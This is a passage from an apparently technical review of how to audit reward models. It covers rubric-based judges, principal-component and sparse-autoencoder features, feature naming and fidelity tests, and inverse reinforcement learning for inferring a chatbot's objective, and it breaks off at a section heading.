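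Bad rubrics changed the results in a test on 300 hard pairs. GPT-5 graded the rubrics for quality, and the researchers tested two judges with both good and bad rubrics.

| Judge trained from | No rubric | Low-quality rubric | High-quality rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3% | 39.6% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 49.3% | 74.7% |

The test is partly circular, because GPT-5 graded each rubric on how well it distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one. It still shows that a rubric that looks clear can make a judge perform worse than it would with no rubric.

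Kawabata and Sugawara respond by training the judge to label each rubric helpful or misleading and to ignore those it labels misleading. This made the judge much less sensitive to bad rubrics. But when the judge ignores a pair's rubric, no written criterion explains its choice, so an auditor of such a system should check how often that happens.

Redundant criteria do less harm to accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that most examples in existing rubric data have at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few at random and retrained the reward model, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. But redundant criteria can mislead a reader about what matters most. If "is well organised" and "is easy to follow" each have a weight of 2 and always receive the same mark, presentation has a total weight of 4. A criterion for the response's accuracy with a weight of 4 would look twice as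 important as either of them, but it would count only as much as presentation does.

### What an auditor should ask for

For each criterion with a large weight, the auditor should ask for example responses that show the judge's mark next to marks from people who hadn't seen the judge's. The examples should include borderline cases and responses of different lengths. Readers can also use them to learn what "respectful" means in practice, which they can't learn from the criterion's wording alone, and the acceptance test can check whether they have learned it.

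Scoring the same response several times shows how much its score varies by chance. Xie and colleagues take a majority vote over ten runs on RewardBench 2, and the auditor should check how often those votes are split. Sun and colleagues use settings that remove most of the randomness, so repeating the same request would reveal little. Swapping the order of the two responses is more informative, because judges often favour whichever response is in a particular position. Stable scores can still be wrong, since a judge that rewards length may do so every time.

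A second judge, preferably from a different developer, should mark the same responses on each criterion. If the two judges disagree on 30% of the marks for "is respectful", the sentence doesn't define a single feature, and its weight applies only to one judge's interpretation. Agreement is weaker evidence that the sentence does define one, because both judges may have learned to favor long answers.

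Finally, the auditor should have the judge score paraphrased criteria. "Is respectful" could become "treats the user with courtesy", once a few people have confirmed that they would score the two the same way. If the judge's scores change much, the reward depends on wording that the reader has no reason to notice. This test is especially important for the system by Sun and colleagues, which can rephrase its criteria to suit each prompt. The auditor therefore also needs the exact sentences that the judge read. A criterion that fails these checks may work better as several narrower ones, such as "does not insult the user" and "does not mock the question", which leave the judge less to interpret.

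## Features discovered in data: principal components and sparse autoencoders

Attribute scores and rubrics require a person or language model to put a quality into words before anyone can measure it. Researchers can instead let an algorithm find the ways in which responses differ, then put those differences into words. This is useful to an auditor because the algorithm may find a feature nobody thought of, such as a confident tone that the reward model favors. But the algorithm doesn't name the features, and the names people give them can be wrong.

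### Principal components of preference pairs

Luo and colleagues start from the internal state φ of a reward model. For each pair in a dataset of 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected response's state from the chosen one's:

d = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻).

They then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each component wᵢ serves as the last layer of its own reward model, which computes the score wᵢᵀφ(x, y). They call the components "heads" and the whole system a Decomposed Reward Model.

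Why should directions of high variation have anything to do with preferences? Luo and colleagues centre the differences so that they average zero, then look for the weights w that maximise the Bradley–Terry objective minus a penalty on large weights:

E[log σ(wᵀd)] − λ‖w‖².

At the maximum the gradient is zero, so E[(1 − σ(wᵀd)) d] = 2λw. When wᵀd is small, 1 − σ(wᵀd) is roughly ½ + c·wᵀd for some constant c. The ½ drops out because d averages zero, which leaves

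cΣw = 2λw, where Σ = E[ddᵀ].

The principal components are the solutions of equations of this form. Luo and colleagues say that the connection is approximate, but the problem seems to be worse than that. The constant c is −¼, and Σ has no negative eigenvalues, so with a positive λ the only solution is w = 0. Centring has removed the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is what a reward model learns from. If μ is that average and it stays in, the same approximation gives

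w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ.

The direction of the reward now depends on μ, which PCA on centred differences doesn't use. PCA finds how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, whether or not annotators care about the difference. If most pairs differ in length and annotators ignore length, the first component will still be length.

The full set of components is still a complete feature basis. But the derivation gives no reason to expect any single component to correspond to something people want, so the evidence for that has to come from the results.

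### Is component 9 a humour feature?

Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 components on pairs from the Reasonable Preference Reversal benchmark, which sorts preferences by attribute. The table compares the components' accuracy with that of a conventional last layer trained on the same data, using a 2-billion-parameter reward model.

| Attribute | Conventional last layer | Best component | Which component |
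|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 (tied) |
| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |
| Humour and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
| Average over attributes | 71.4% | 73.5% | 0 |

The comparison favours the components, because each figure in the third column comes from the best of 100 components, chosen on the test data. Each attribute has a little over 80 pairs, and on 80 pairs the best of 100 components with random predictions would get about 64% right. Component 9's 96.4% on humour is far above that, so it tracks something that separates the preferred response from the other one in those pairs.

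Calling it a humour feature would still be a mistake. The same component ties for the best score on user-friendliness, and an auditor who had looked at that row first would have called it a friendliness feature. It may measure a casual tone, which funny and friendly responses tend to share. If so, a compliance reader who saw "humour" in the report would not know that the model rewards a chatty reply to someone who has just been bereaved.

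To justify the name, the auditor would need pairs in which the funnier response is less friendly, and pairs that differ in tone but contain no jokes. The overlap also depends on the model. In an 8-billion-parameter reward model, components 7 and 37 tie for the best score on humour. Component 37 also scores best on linguistic creativity, while component 10 scores best on user-friendliness.

Luo and colleagues didn't examine the components by hand, and they left automatic naming to future work. They mainly used the components to adapt a reward model to a new user by fitting a mixture to a few examples. With five examples per attribute on the smaller model, the conventional last layer averaged 71.4%, a mixture of 100 random directions averaged 84.8%, and a mixture of 100 principal components averaged 90.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having many directions to mix rather than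 from PCA.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

PCA gives every response a nonzero value on nearly every component. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each response with only a few features, drawn from a dictionary that is usually much larger than φ. In the TopK version, an encoder first computes a value for every entry in the dictionary and keeps only the K largest:

z = TopK(W_enc(φ − b)).

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original state from what is left:

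φ̂ = W_dec z + b.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries, and b is a learned offset. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimize the squared error ‖φ − φ̂‖². For example, if the dictionary has four entries, K is 2, and the encoder computes 2.1, 0.3, 1.4 and −0.5, TopK keeps 2.1 and 1.4 and sets the rest to zero. The rebuilt state is then 2.1 times the first entry plus 1.4 times the third, plus b. Other versions replace the fixed K with a penalty for large values of z.

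The limit on active features partly determines the axes, which the reward alone leaves undetermined. A rotated dictionary would generally need more than K active entries to rebuild the same states, so its error under that limit would be higher. Researchers hope that the learned axes match human concepts, though the loss does not require this. Their theory is that any one text involves only a few of the many concepts a language model can represent.

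The loss also doesn't depend on the reward. If an auditor trains an SAE on a finished reward model and uses φ̂ to describe the score, the residual is wᵀ(φ − φ̂). Suppose φ varies equally in 100 independent directions, the reward depends on only one of them, and the SAE misses that one but reproduces the other 99 perfectly. The SAE has captured 99% of the variation in φ and none of the variation in the reward, so the auditor has to measure the residual in the reward directly.

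### A reward model with a dictionary inside

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this residual by making the SAE part of the reward model. Their system, SARM, scores a response as

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M,

where M is the size of the dictionary. As in a strict concept bottleneck, the score has no other inputs.

They build SARM in two stages. First, they run a Llama 3 language model on 50 million text sequences, about a billion tokens, and train an SAE on the internal state halfway up the network. They use only the state at the last token of each sentence, hoping to capture the meaning of the sentence and avoid features for individual words. Second, they remove the upper half of the network, attach the SAE's encoder to the middle layer and freeze the encoder. They then train the lower half and the weights w on about 80,000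 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Unlike ArmoRM, SARM doesn't require ratings of honesty or helpfulness.

The dictionary is 16 times as wide as the internal state, and K, the number of features active for each response, is 3/64 of the internal state's width. For a model of width 4,096, the dictionary has 65,536 features and K is 192.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model from the Skywork series and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Its lead over the Skywork model came mostly from questions with several equally good answers (79.6 against 71.7), and it did slightly worse on safety (91.3 against 94.2) and factuality (68.5 against 69.7). Zhang and colleagues don't report a model with the same depth and training but a conventional last layer, so it's hard to say whether the SAE contributed to the lead. In a more informative comparison, they replaced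 the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the score fell to 68.4. The pretrained dictionary therefore seems to contain something useful for predicting preferences, although that doesn't mean its features are readable.

### What 192 active features mean for a reader

A compliance reader can't add up 192 contributions, and comparing two responses may involve up to 384. One remedy is to show her only the largest, but how much information this loses depends on how the contributions are distributed. Suppose two responses differ on 192 features, and the contributions to the difference in score are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero. The ten largest then account for about 29% of the variance. If the reader chooses between the responses using the sum of those ten, she will agree with the reward model on about 68% of pairs. Real contributions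 may be more concentrated, which would help her, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how concentrated they are.

The ten features would also change from one pair to the next. A reader might be able to follow an explanation of a single decision, but she would have to work through thousands of entries to understand the reward model as a whole or check its weights against a policy.

The model may not need so many active features. In tests on a smaller Llama model, cutting them from 144 to 48 lowered the RewardBench 2 score by only half a point, and halving the dictionary didn't lower it at all. Zhang and colleagues didn't try fewer than 48, so the effect of cutting to ten is unknown.

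Some of the feature names are also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read text that activated each feature, write a short explanation and rate from 1 to 5 how consistent the examples were. The name "Harmful actions and advice" seems sensible for feature 17289, which has a negative weight and is active on text about stealing credit card details and deleting evidence. The name "Ethical considerations" is less convincing for feature 60427, which has a positive weight, because one of its three published examples is a closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. If that example is typical, a chatbot trained on this reward could be rewarded for ending every answer with an offer of further help, while a reader would see only a reward for ethics. One sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice".

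GPT-4o's rating doesn't settle such cases. It judged consistency on the examples from which it wrote the explanation, with no check on new text. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that some features may have unclear meanings, because SAE training offers no guarantee that features match human concepts. (They also test whether changing the weight of one safety feature changes the scores, choosing the feature by a rule from a related method called SAFER.)

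### When the layers beneath the encoder change

A feature's meaning can change during reward training even when the encoder is frozen. The value of feature i depends on eᵢᵀ(φ − b), where eᵢ is the encoder's fixed row of weights for that feature and φ is the internal state produced by the layers below. SARM's second stage retrains those layers. If training changes φ to φ + δ, the feature's value before TopK changes by eᵢᵀδ. Suppose a feature responded only to politeness in the original language model. If reward training shifts φ along eᵢ whenever a response agrees with the user, the feature now responds to agreement too, which is another case of leakage.

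The version of SARM with a random encoder still scored higher than ArmoRM, even though its features had no meaning to begin with. If Zhang and colleagues froze the random encoder as they froze the original, the lower layers must have learned to send preference information through arbitrary features.

Drift is probably smaller in the real SARM, because the second stage amounts to fewer than 500 updates with a small learning rate and the pretrained features were already useful. Zhang and colleagues also waited until after reward training to name the features, so the names at least describe the finished model. An auditor who borrowed names from a catalogue of the original language model's features could not assume the same.

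Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether features keep their meanings through reward training, but an auditor with access to the network from before and after training could do so with little compute. She would run the same few thousand responses through both versions and correlate each feature's two sets of values. A feature with a low correlation needs a new description. She could also reattach the decoder, which SARM discards, and check whether it still reconstructs the internal state. If the reconstruction error has grown a lot, the dictionary no longer describes what the lower layers compute.

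### Thirty-two features for a dataset

At the other extreme, Movva and colleagues use a dictionary of only 32 features, with about four active for each pair of responses. They train a separate SAE for each of seven datasets of human comparisons, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

A general-purpose embedding model turns each response in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the SAE learns to reconstruct the difference between the two lists. Its features can have positive or negative values. For the feature "uses emojis", a positive value means the first response uses them more, a negative value means the second does, and zero means the two don't differ in this way. Ordinary SAEs, which don't allow negative values, tended to learn each concept twice, once for each response.

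Movva and colleagues then fit a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from the features. They compare it with a regression on all 1,536 embedding numbers and with a fine-tuned reward model. The table shows the AUC on five of the datasets, with the recovered signal in the last column.

| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
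| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

(The 67% is the mean of the five percentages. Computing it from the two mean AUCs gives 65%.)

An average of 67% is impressive for so few features, but an auditor should also look at the range. The features do nearly as well as the reward model on LMArena, a site where the public votes between chatbots, but miss 70% of the signal on HH-RLHF.

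Most of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the SAE is applied, because regression on the full embeddings reaches only 0.647. Across the five datasets, the SAE features keep 84% of the embeddings' gain on average, so a better SAE could recover at most the remaining 16%. The rest of the gap to the reward model comes from information that the regression on embeddings can't use.

One candidate is the prompt, which the embeddings leave out because adding it in a simple way made little difference on average. On HH-RLHF, however, terms that combined the prompt with the response raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. An audit for flattery needs this combination, because from the response alone the SAE can learn a feature for "agrees with the user" but can't represent whether the user was right unless the response indicates it.

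A discovered feature's name can mislead when it leaves out the prompt. On Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability win 34 percentage points less often, after controlling for length. In the examples, people had asked for help with an outfit for a formal event or with building a website, and the losing response lectured them about sustainability. This suggests that the annotators disliked the unrequested advice. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A more accurate name for the feature would be "brings up sustainability when nobody asked".

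An auditor could adapt the method by training the small SAE on differences in the reward model's own φ. That state depends on the prompt and contains everything that affects the score. It is unknown whether 32 features would be enough to describe it, since Movva and colleagues tested only general-purpose embeddings.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues take five pairs from the top 5% of its values and prompt GPT-5 to describe what distinguishes the two responses. They repeat this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. They then test each description's fidelity, meaning how well it predicts when the feature is active. For each candidate, a smaller GPT-5 model labels 300 new pairs +1 if the first response fits the description better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. Fidelity is the correlation between these labels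 and the feature's values. They keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, and keep the feature only if that correlation is statistically significant after a correction for testing 32 features.

This improves on asking a model whether its own examples look consistent, because the description has to work on pairs it wasn't written from. It also allows a fair comparison between kinds of features. With the same naming procedure, an average of 19.6 of the SAE's 32 features got a description that passed, compared with 12.7 of the 32 embedding entries with the highest variance and 4.9 of the top 32 principal components. Principal components are apparently harder to describe than individual embedding entries, which suggests that Luo and colleagues' heads may also be hard to name.

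The test is easy to pass, however. With 300 pairs and the correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant, and a description with that correlation accounts for only around 3% of the variation in the feature's values. The SAE features had a mean fidelity of 0.33, or about 11% of the variation. Part of the shortfall comes from the scale, since a judge with three possible answers can't match a continuous value. But if the values were normally distributed, a judge who always named the right response would still reach a correlation of about 0.80, far above 0.33. Movva and colleagues say that a short description will rarely capture a feature completely, and they recommend reading examples across the range of its values.

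Their test also samples only pairs where the feature is active, so it can show that a feature described as "uses emojis" fires on pairs without emojis, but not that it stays at zero on many pairs with them. An auditor should add pairs in which the feature is zero and count how often the description fits anyway. It would be better still to have compliance readers answer in place of the smaller GPT-5 model on part of the sample, to measure whether the people who rely on the description can apply it.

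There is some direct evidence that people and language models read descriptions differently. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used an automated procedure to sort SAE features into categories such as "style" and "alignment" based on their written explanations, then compared the results with sorting by hand. The Matthews correlation between the two, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.448 to 0.764. Agreement was decent, but at the lower end an auditor would put quite a few features in the wrong category.

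### Who has checked the features

Movva and colleagues compared the features with the explanations that annotators wrote for their choices in part of Community Alignment. The SAE never saw these explanations. On 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

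The 27-point gap is good evidence that the features are related to what people noticed. It is weaker evidence about what people preferred, because the checking model was told to ignore direction. A feature described as "avoids discussing AI" counted as a match even if the annotator praised a discussion of AI.

Movva and colleagues also had three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rate 47 features. These were the ten most predictive features in each of five datasets, minus three that weren't statistically significant in combination with the others. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

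These three raters are not compliance readers, and they are used to phrases like "meta questions" and to features being present to a degree. They also rated the wording, and nobody asked them to predict a preference or find an altered weight. Some of the descriptions could easily confuse a newcomer. "Does not use an economic or financial framing" is phrased as a negation, like the child-welfare feature "role of child is sibling is FALSE", so a negative weight on it would give the reader a double negative to work out. The auditor can fix this description by removing the "not" and reversing the sign of the weight.

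Movva and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a different embedding model and a different random starting point, and found broadly similar features. They paired features from the two runs by how similar their descriptions were. Some of the pairs would not satisfy a compliance reader. For example, one pair consists of withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action and giving a brief answer that lacks detail, although a policy would normally require the first and discourage the second.

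### Larger dictionaries

A list of 32 may simply be too short to include a rare but serious preference. Movva and colleagues tried dictionaries of 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. Going from 32 to 128 lowered the share of features that had a good description and didn't duplicate another from 39.3% to 29.2%. The AUC didn't improve. (Their comparison with PCA puts the figure for 32 features at 18.0 out of 32, which is 56%, and they don't explain the difference.)

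They settled on 32 features, which is reasonable for summarising a dataset but less clearly so for an audit. With a larger dictionary, the share of usable features fell but their number rose, from 24 to 72 on Community Alignment. If one of the extra features were "endorses a false belief" and it mattered in only a few pairs, the AUC would hardly change. An auditor could train the larger dictionary and search its descriptions for anything the policy covers, though most of what she reads will be repetitive.

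The strongest argument for the method is that it found preferences nobody had told it to look for. On LMArena, refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 points. The refused requests were often toxic, and voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. Movva and colleagues also ran Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles to explain them. None of its top principles for LMArena mentioned the preference for unsafe answers. Of 50 candidate features from each method, 43 from Movva and colleagues' method significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI.

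### Directions without a weighted sum

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use an existing SAE to build a lightweight reward model. They select the top 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses than on rejected ones, and the top 128 for the reverse. They then project the internal state φ onto each of these 256 dictionary entries and feed the results to a small neural network that outputs the score.

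Two of these choices make the system harder to audit. First, the small network isn't a weighted sum, so no feature has a weight that a reader could check. Second, the network's inputs are projections of φ onto the SAE's dictionary entries, not the SAE's feature values. An SAE feature is zero on most responses, and its description was written for the few on which it is active. The projection onto the same entry is almost never zero, so the description may not apply to it.

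The results also cast doubt on how much the SAE contributes. On a safety dataset, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.4% with the selected directions, 93.0% with random directions, 92.4% with the raw SAE values and 94.7% with the whole internal state. Two other datasets show a similar pattern. SparseRM did have a small advantage in choosing training data for a chatbot, with 79.9% on the safety test against 78.7% for the version that uses the whole state. That advantage may be a good reason to use SparseRM, but it has little to do with how readable the features are. Liu and colleagues explain only four of the features, including "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks".

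### Splitting and absorption

Two well-known properties of SAEs suggest that their features are not the natural units of the reward model, so even a complete dictionary might not settle what the model responds to.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. An SAE with 32 entries might learn "endorses a false belief", while a larger one learns separate entries for false beliefs about medicine, history and sport. Neither list is more correct, but if the auditor ranks features by how much of the score they explain overall and reports only the top ones, the broad feature may be included while each of the narrow ones is left out.

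Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a is the direction for agreeing with the user and b is the direction for endorsing something false, so that a response which endorses a user's mistake has the state a + b. A dictionary with entries a and b needs two active features to describe that response, while one with entries a and a + b needs only one. Both need only one for harmless agreement. Because the SAE is limited to a few active features, training favours the second dictionary. Its entry a will look like "agrees with the user" to anyone who reads its examples, but it does not activate on responses that endorse a user's mistake, where the agreement is a problem.

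Suppose the reward model gives 0.1 points for a and 0.7 for b. With the second dictionary, the weights are 0.1 on "agrees with the user" and 0.8 on the combined entry. If the combined entry gets a good name, absorption helps the auditor, because this entry is the single feature she was looking for. If it is rare and nobody names it, the report lists agreement at +0.1, which looks harmless. The fidelity test wouldn't catch the error, since it excludes pairs where the feature is zero.

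Movva and colleagues' SAE includes a partial remedy called a Matryoshka loss. Training minimizes the sum of two errors, one from rebuilding the input with all 32 features and one from rebuilding it with only the first eight. If feature a is among the first eight and the combined entry isn't, the second error rises unless a is also active on the problem responses. This discourages absorption in the first eight features, which are the broadest, but not in the rest.

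Features can also be entangled in ways their names don't suggest. Ferrao and colleagues trained a small add-on that improves a chatbot's fit to human preferences by turning SAE features up and down. With this add-on, one model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 76% to zero. The researchers suspect that the features needed for preferences were entangled with those needed for maths, but they didn't establish the cause.

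### Weak gains in probing

If SAE features are the concepts that a language model uses, they should make it easier to detect those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline ran on the front page. For the SAE probes, they picked the features whose average values differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. The baseline probes used the internal state directly.

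To imitate what a practitioner would do, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option slightly lowered average performance on new data. Including them gave no average benefit when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. In a direct comparison where some training labels were deliberately wrong, SAE probes did no better than a conventional probe. They often did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language.

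The descriptions help explain one of these failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features. One responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe's AUC on new data by 0.024. But Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that all eight features were necessary for recognising politicians, so a concept that people express in one word may be spread over several features.

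Defenders of SAEs can reply that probing is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, while SAEs are meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks, and cite work by Smith and Brinkmann in which SAEs identified misaligned features in a preference model. The preference for unsafe answers on LMArena is another example of what SAEs can find.

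The reply only partly succeeds. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on tasks closer to discovery, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results. Still, an auditor can get leads from SAE features even if they aren't the model's natural units. If a dictionary entry leads her to suspect that the reward model favours a confident tone, she can collect a few hundred responses that people have labelled as confident or not, and train a conventional probe on those. The report would then list a measurement of confident tone that people have checked, which doesn't depend on how well the original SAE entry matched its name.

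## Features for objectives inferred from an agent's behaviour

The previous sections assumed that the auditor could run the reward model. But a company that licenses a chatbot may get only the chatbot, because the developer has deleted the reward model or won't share it. The auditor then has to infer a reward that would explain the agent's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). She still has to choose features first, but now her choice affects which reward she finds, as well as how easily a compliance reader can follow it.

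### Feature expectations

In the simplest kind of IRL, the reward in each state s is a weighted sum of features, wᵀφ(s), and the auditor has to find w. She starts by adding up how much of each feature the agent collects. For a policy π, the feature expectations are

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the agent passes through and γ is the discount factor. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's expected total reward is wᵀμ(π). If the agent is good at earning its reward, this number should be higher for the observed policy than for any other.

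Max-margin IRL, which Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, adapt to language models, turns this into a search. It looks for the w, of length at most 1, that gives the observed policy π_E the largest lead over its closest rival:

w = argmax [ min over rivals π of wᵀ(μ(π_E) − μ(π)) ].

The algorithm starts with a random policy as its only comparison policy. It finds the reward weights w, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, adds that policy to the comparison set and repeats. It stops when the newest policy scores almost as well as the observed policy.

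### One route, two rewards

Suppose an auditor watches a robot carry coffee through an office. A person is working at a laptop in the middle of the room, and the robot always makes a short detour around them. The auditor counts three features for each possible route, with γ = 1.

| Route | Steps over the laptop | Steps near the person | Total steps | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
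| Straight | 2 | 2 | 4 | −8 | −8 |
| Short detour (observed) | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| Long detour | 0 | 0 | 8 | −8 | −8 |

Both rewards take off one point per step. Reward A also takes off two points for each step over the laptop, and reward B takes off two for each step near the person. The short detour scores best by two points under either reward, so the auditor can't tell whether the robot is protecting the laptop or the person. She can't tell how strong the penalty is either, since a penalty of −200 would explain the route as well as −2 does.

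Max-margin IRL still returns a single answer, here a weight of −0.58 on each of the three features. A compliance reader would conclude that the robot gives laptops and people equal weight. The equal weights come from the limit on the length of w, and nothing in the robot's behaviour supports them.

Without the restriction to three features, the ambiguity is much worse. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known result about agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Pick any number you like for each state. There is then a reward function that makes the observed policy optimal and gives every state exactly the long-run value you picked. (This is the freedom that potential shaping exploits.)

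Watching the agent in a second environment can help. If the person goes to lunch and leaves the laptop behind, a robot with reward A still makes the detour, while one with reward B goes straight. Rolland and colleagues give a matrix-rank test for whether two environments differ enough to determine the reward up to a constant. They also prove that no number of environments is enough if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. An agent that can't affect the weather behaves the same whether or not its reward includes a bonus for sunshine.

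### Why a short list gives a definite answer

The reward is easier to determine when the auditor allows fewer features, as Rolland and colleagues show for rewards that are weighted sums of features. But their result assumes that the true reward can be written as a weighted sum of the chosen features, which an auditor who is inferring the reward cannot check directly.

Suppose the auditor leaves the laptop out of her list of features. The remaining features still explain the robot's detour perfectly, but only as avoiding people. If the robot is actually avoiding the laptop, her report is wrong, and she can't detect the error from the fit.

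If she leaves out the person too, only the total number of steps remains. A negative weight favours the straight route and a positive one favours the long detour, so no weight makes the short detour best. Many IRL methods assume that the agent picks each route with probability proportional to exp(reward). On that assumption, the best weight is zero, which gives the observed route a probability of one in three, the same as guessing. This failure is less of a problem because she can see it, whereas a short list is most misleading when one of its features can stand in for the missing one.

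A very long list has the opposite problem, because many different objectives can fit the same behaviour. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop. A robot that learns from raw positions and angles could conclude that the person likes curved paths, or cares only about keeping the cup upright. It would need many varied demonstrations to rule out these explanations.

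### A first audit of language models

A chatbot's response counts as a single action, so its feature expectations are the average features of its responses. Joselowitz and colleagues trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They used a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew what the audit should find. The inferred reward was a linear layer on top of the original model's frozen internal state. They fitted it to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with a heavier penalty for pairs ranked in the wrong order.

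The inferred rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with an accuracy of 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. According to an appendix, however, the smaller model's reward caught 50% of toxic test comments and passed 99.2% of the others, which would give an accuracy of 74.6%, not 84.2%, if the test set had equal numbers of each. The training sentences seem to have come from a labelled public dataset, used in place of perfect demonstrations. If so, the main result is closer to ordinary text classification than to an audit of what the two models wrote.

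A smaller experiment used the model's own outputs, with the model completing sentences such as "The manager is" with an adjective. The inferred reward sorted these outputs into two groups with 75% precision and 90% recall, but it ranked them much less accurately, with a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the true reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saw the ambiguity directly in the rewards they saved after each of 60 training passes on the smaller model. Eight of these rewards scored similarly high when used as classifiers, but some gave large penalties to toxic text and others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. Part of this difference may be harmless, since adding the same constant to every text's reward can turn penalties into bonuses.

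They regard the variety as a strength because, in their view, the different rewards reflect different human preferences, and a practitioner can choose the one that suits the task. That may be reasonable for someone training a new model. An auditor can't do the same because she needs to find out what this particular model learned, and choosing the most attractive explanation would put her own preferences into the report.

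The features Joselowitz and colleagues used don't help a compliance reader, because they are entries in the model's internal state and have no clear meaning. The paper argues that the weights show what a model promotes or suppresses because each feature has a clear meaning, but that applies to some features it suggests, such as indicators for slurs, and not to the ones it used. The inferred reward also changed with wording. When they paraphrased a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia article, the toxicity classifier's score rose only from 5.21 to 5.28, while the larger model's inferred reward fell from 18.28 to 7.75.

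### A distribution over objectives

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) respond to the ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over the weights. They use the same kind of reward, a weighted sum of a frozen model's internal state. Each weight starts with a normal distribution centred on zero. They compare text from the trained model with text from the original one, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to update the distribution. They add the data in five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round produced.

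They tested seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, mainly on reducing toxicity. A classifier again supplied the true reward. The table shows what the five rounds changed for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUC for spotting toxic text | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant (lower means a narrower distribution) | −196 | −897 |
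| Uncertainty due to the weights, on single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |

The fall in the log-determinant that Bou and colleagues describe as dramatic is summed over 2,048 weights, one for each entry in the model's internal state. It amounts to a drop of about 16% in a typical weight's standard deviation.

The fall is also hard to interpret. In exact Bayesian inference, splitting the data into rounds does not change the final distribution. If the single round used all the data, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation. If it used only a fifth of the data, the distribution narrowed because there was more data, which would happen even with badly chosen features.

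A more serious problem is that the approximation treats the weights as independent. In the office example, the robot's route gives some information about the sum of the laptop and person weights but none about how that sum is divided. The true distribution is therefore a long ridge, on which one weight goes up as the other goes down. The approximation can't represent this ridge and tends to cover only a small region in the middle of it. If the errors in two weights have a correlation of −0.95, the approximation gives standard deviations less than a third of the true ones, so it understates the kind of ambiguity that the audit is supposed to measure.

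### The shortcuts it exposed

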